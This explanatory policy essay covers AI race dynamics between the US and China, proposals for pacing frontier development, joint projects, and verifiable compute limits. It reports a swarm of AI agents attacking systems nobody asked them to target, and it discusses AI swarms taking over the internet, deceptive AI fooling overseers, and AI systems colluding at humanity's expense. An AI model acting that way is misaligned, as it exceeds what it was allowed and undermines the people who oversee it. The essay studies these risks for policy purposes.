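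Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether a lead would be decisive. Usage data from the coding tool Cursor show that the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. This is good evidence that no company had gained lasting control of the market for AI coding models. It is weaker evidence about war or espionage, where being a few months ahead at the right moment could matter more.

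### Does slowing down require a lead?

Since September 2026, the argument for a lead has become tied to proposals for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

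According to Bauschard, the September essay also set a limit: developers in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese ones. Suppose the leader works at a fraction s of full speed and the follower at full speed. A lead of L months then lasts for:

L / (1 − s)

At half speed, a lead of seven and a half months lasts 15 months. The leader makes seven and a half months of progress in that time, so it gains seven and a half months for safety research. The pace changes how long the lead lasts, but the time gained always equals the lead. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore use up a lead of a year or two, which is almost exactly what Anthropic hopes to secure. This helps explain why he wants to slow down and tighten export controls at the same time.

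In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into legislative proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

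The numbers support him on the waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long different measures would delay AI:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

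These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waiting period applies to every improvement. But even the longest delay is shorter than the current American lead. Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead by much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current demands would use up perhaps 1% to 2% of a tenfold compute advantage. By the catch-up formula, a country that lost 2% of its compute would lose less than four days of its lead.

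Parrack goes further and argues that the United States should protect its lead in compute rather than its lead in months, because compute is the more durable advantage and a country keeps it when it slows its research. He estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast, since research speeds up less than proportionally with resources. If their software were equally good, the American developer could match the Chinese developer's pace with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

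If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, Parrack calculates that the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. But an American developer that tried to match a pooled Chinese project alone would have little left for anything else. Half of China's compute at the end of 2025 was about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Anthropic had in total.

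Slowing down may also shrink the US lead over China less than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Time spent on security also protects the lead, since China could wipe it out by stealing a model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from.

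Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he doubts that any American lead over China would be nearly that long. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

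In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei and Lifland still disagree about what the United States should do before it has an agreement, which depends largely on how hard AI safety turns out to be. A modest lead would allow time for a few extra months of safety work, but ten years of it would require China's consent.

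In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing it down, and was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei's later proposals partly meet this objection by giving the government the final say. Under those proposals, American companies would no longer count as separate poles, because the government could block their training runs.

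### One joint project

Allied governments could combine separate AI developers as well as regulate them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs. It would start as a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, then absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

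Belfield starts with cost. By 2030, a frontier training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Almost no company could pay for that, so the choice would be between a few technology giants, separate national projects and a joint one. This part of his case has weakened since 2024, because investors have provided far more money than he expected. Anthropic, which was a small company then, now has about $800 billion of chip contracts.

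The security argument has aged better. Belfield cites a scale from RAND with five levels of protection for AI models. In 2024 no developer had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and only the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. Securing one project to that standard is easier than securing five. If a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of robbing any one developer, and five developers have equally good models, its chance of getting at least one is:

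1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A single project would be a more attractive target, so the chance that someone steals from it might be above 20%, but it is probably below 67%.

A joint project would also end the race among its members. Today, a developer that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't. A single project could wait another month without that worry, although it would still face pressure from China.

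Merging the five main American developers into one would remove several checks at once. A customer who distrusts one developer can now go to another, and a researcher who thinks an employer is reckless can join a competitor. Outsiders can also compare models, so they may notice a flaw that one company has hidden if other companies' models don't share it. After a merger, the combined developer's staff and member governments would have to provide all of this oversight. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that they could. It warns that an organisation with ultimate power invites fierce internal competition for control, which often favours ruthless people.

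Including allies is the best answer to this problem. Belfield thinks an allied project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single country. That is plausible if the allies get real powers, such as a veto over military uses or their own copies of the models. But if all the data centres are in the United States, an ally that objects may be able to do little except leave.

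Governments could get some of the benefits of a merger by having separate companies share security standards, evaluators and information about attacks, as in the first two steps of Amodei's September plan. He notes that some forms of coordination would face legal obstacles and need government support. This would do less to slow a race than a joint project, but if one company went wrong, its competitors would still be there.

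### The case for several independent centres

Supporters of a multipolar outcome argue that no institution is trustworthy enough to control advanced AI alone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists several dangers of centralisation besides corruption. If the only project had an accident, there would be no other project to respond. Attackers and extortionists would have one obvious target. A single organisation would also tend to spend less on attacking its own systems to find their flaws than several competitors would together, so a deceptive AI might be more likely to fool it. Finally, if rival states have weapons that could destroy civilisation, a credible attempt at dominance could provoke a first strike.

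Having AI systems of different designs might also help people keep control of them. One model can check another's work or argue against it in front of a human judge, and this is more convincing if the two have little in common and are less likely to collude. If two AI systems too powerful for people to control came into conflict, human support might still decide which one won. But the two systems might instead make a deal at humanity's expense, especially if they could check each other's promises better than people could.

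Resilience is easier to put into numbers. Suppose each of n projects has a small chance p of losing control of its AI in a given year, and the other projects manage to contain a share c of these accidents. The chance of an accident that nobody contains is roughly:

n × p × (1 − c)

A single project has no others to help it, so its chance is p. Several projects are safer than one only if c is greater than 1 − 1/n:

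| Number of projects | Share of accidents the others must contain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 30 | 97% |

A few projects could plausibly meet this standard if defence is about as easy as attack, but thirty probably couldn't. The calculation also assumes that p is the same however many projects there are. In practice, racing would make each of several projects more dangerous, while a monopoly might become careless because it would have no rivals to be compared with.

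The calculation gives people who mainly fear accidents a reason to prefer fewer projects, but it covers only accidents. A single project whose AI works perfectly can still do great harm if the people in charge use it to take power. Adding independent projects reduces that danger because others can resist, so someone who mainly fears tyranny has reason to prefer more of them.

The risk of deliberate attacks by small groups is a reason not to spread AI very widely. An engineered pathogen might be hard to contain no matter how many responsible governments have their own AI. The risk therefore depends on how governments spread compute. Helping a few democracies build data centres adds only a few actors, who answer to voters. But publishing a frontier model's parameters makes it available to everyone with a few dozen chips, and Anthropic points out that users can then remove the model's safeguards.

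A multipolar outcome might end badly even if the owners of compute are responsible. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines competing companies adopting AI tools that help managers make decisions. The tools work so well that they replace the managers and then most of the other staff. Automated companies trade more and more with one another, and those that slow down to look after human interests lose business to those that don't.

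People eventually realise that this web of companies is pursuing production for its own sake. By then they depend on it for their basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. This happens without any company planning it or any single AI seizing power. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because if any one participant dropped out, another would take its place and the process would continue.

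One objection to Critch's story is that AI systems that truly served their owners would warn them long before the air ran out, and could help them negotiate rules to prevent it. The story is more convincing if the systems serve a narrower goal, such as profit, or if each owner sees the danger but would lose out to competitors by stopping alone. Countries already struggle to agree on pollution limits, even though they understand the problem. Spreading compute among more companies would make such rules harder to negotiate. Concentrating it in a single company would reduce competition, but a company that pursued only production could cause the same harm by itself.

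### Limits that rivals could check

Rivals could keep AI multipolar and still reduce the dangers of racing by agreeing to limit how fast or how far each develops it. They wouldn't trust each other's word, so inspectors would need to be able to check the limits, which makes compute the most promising thing to limit.

They would begin with the chips. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which every advanced chip has a unique number in a registry. Owners would record each sale, and auditors would visit data centres to see whether randomly chosen chips were where the registry put them. If an owner has diverted a share f of its chips, the chance that n random checks find at least one missing is:

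1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Three hundred checks would have a 95% chance of catching a country that had diverted 1% of its chips. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips the country has, so they wouldn't require many inspectors.

The registry can't reveal chips that were never in it, such as smuggled ones. Inspectors would have to look for hidden data centres by their power use, cooling equipment and construction, and station staff at the factories. Monitoring the factories is much easier because the supply chain is concentrated. Belfield notes that each type of equipment or material controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Inspectors at the few plants that make high-bandwidth memory could work out roughly how many new AI chips anyone could build.

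Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn something about what the chips are doing without seeing companies' secrets. In one method Belfield describes, the inspector sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip can answer in time, but one busy training a model can't. The inspector learns only whether the chip is in use. This could verify a promise to leave half of a data centre idle. It is harder to verify that a busy chip is serving customers and not training a new model. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that they are training a model together, but newer methods of training across distant sites reduce that traffic.

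A cap on training runs limits the total number of calculations that go into a model. For N chips, each with a peak speed s, the total after time t is:

C = N × s × u × t

Here u is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format common for training, and 40% is a reasonable guess for u. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold for extra regulation in Belfield's survey, would then need about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. Inspectors could mostly ignore sites with a few thousand chips unless many of those sites were working together.

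A fixed cap would constrain capabilities less each year. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations three years from now will be as good as one 27 times larger today. Belfield expects his threshold for regulation to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few frontier models. At that rate of progress, a cap meant to hold capabilities steady would have to fall by two-thirds a year, which would bring ever smaller data centres under inspection.

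A cap on single training runs also leaves most research untouched, since final training runs account for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending. Lifland and his colleagues therefore favour capping all the compute that developers use for research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards. Capability limits target the danger more directly, but Belfield points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Rivals would also have to test each other's secret models and agree on what counts as safe. A research cap is cruder, but compliance can largely be checked using chip counts and usage records.

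Concentrated ownership makes compute easy to find, but it also makes such an agreement hard to trust. Suppose inspectors miss 1% of each country's chips. Based on figures for the end of 2025, that would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 20,000 in China. In 90 days, the hidden American chips could perform a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, four times the cap in the example, while the hidden Chinese chips could not reach the cap. The inspections would therefore protect the United States from Chinese cheating better than they would protect China from American cheating.

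Enforcement has a similar bias. Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance with international rules, which would give most countries a strong reason to join. But the suppliers are the United States and its allies, so China could reasonably see the agreement as today's export controls written into a treaty. The United States would have to offer something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips for as long as China complied, and let foreign inspectors into American data centres. Partly for this kind of reason, Belfield would also have his proposed international agency promote research and share its benefits.

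Anthropic and the economics blog Noahpinion think a larger American lead would make China more willing to agree to limits, because the Chinese government seeks power and would have less to gain from racing if it were clearly behind. Nuclear history gives some reason for doubt. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in size. A weaker country may refuse limits that would keep it behind for good.

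The terms of a deal could make up for this. If each country could use only half of its compute for research, the United States would keep its whole advantage. If both had the same absolute cap on research compute, China would match the United States in research, but the United States could still run many times as many AI workers. Parrack's argument suggests that the United States could accept the second deal if it trusted the inspections.

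Governments have taken only small steps so far. Amodei notes that the White House agreed with China in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends using the two countries' AI talks to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify limits. It made the proposal after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity for an international slowdown. Preparing early makes sense because the nuclear inspection regime took decades to develop, and AI might automate its own research within a few years.

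### How the policies compare

| Policy | Effect on the number of poles | Main benefit for safety | Main danger | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead for the US and its allies | Weakens or removes China as a pole, keeps several American companies | Time to slow down without falling behind | Provokes China, relies on American restraint | Moderate, since chip sales could resume |
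| Licences and waiting periods in the US | Companies stop being poles, countries hardly affected | Stops reckless training runs at home | Little effect abroad, gives the government great power | Fairly easy, by changing the law |
| One allied project | Several American poles become one | Better security, no race among members | Few checks if it fails or someone captures it | Very hard |
| Compute for more countries | Adds poles if they can also secure new chips | No single point of failure | More racing and more possible accidents | Hard once the data centres exist |
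| Publishing frontier models | Adds many users but few poles | Outsiders can study the models | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Impossible |
| Limits agreed between rivals | Keeps the existing poles but restrains them | Slows the race for everyone | Cheating, or a sudden collapse of the agreement | Easy, perhaps too easy |

A government can combine some of these policies, but the order matters. A chip registry and better security would help under nearly all of them and wouldn't commit anyone to a particular number of poles. Merging the developers first would simplify inspections in the United States, but China might take it as the start of a race and refuse to negotiate. Publishing a model with dangerous capabilities would weaken any later agreement, because inspectors would have to watch everyone able to run it.
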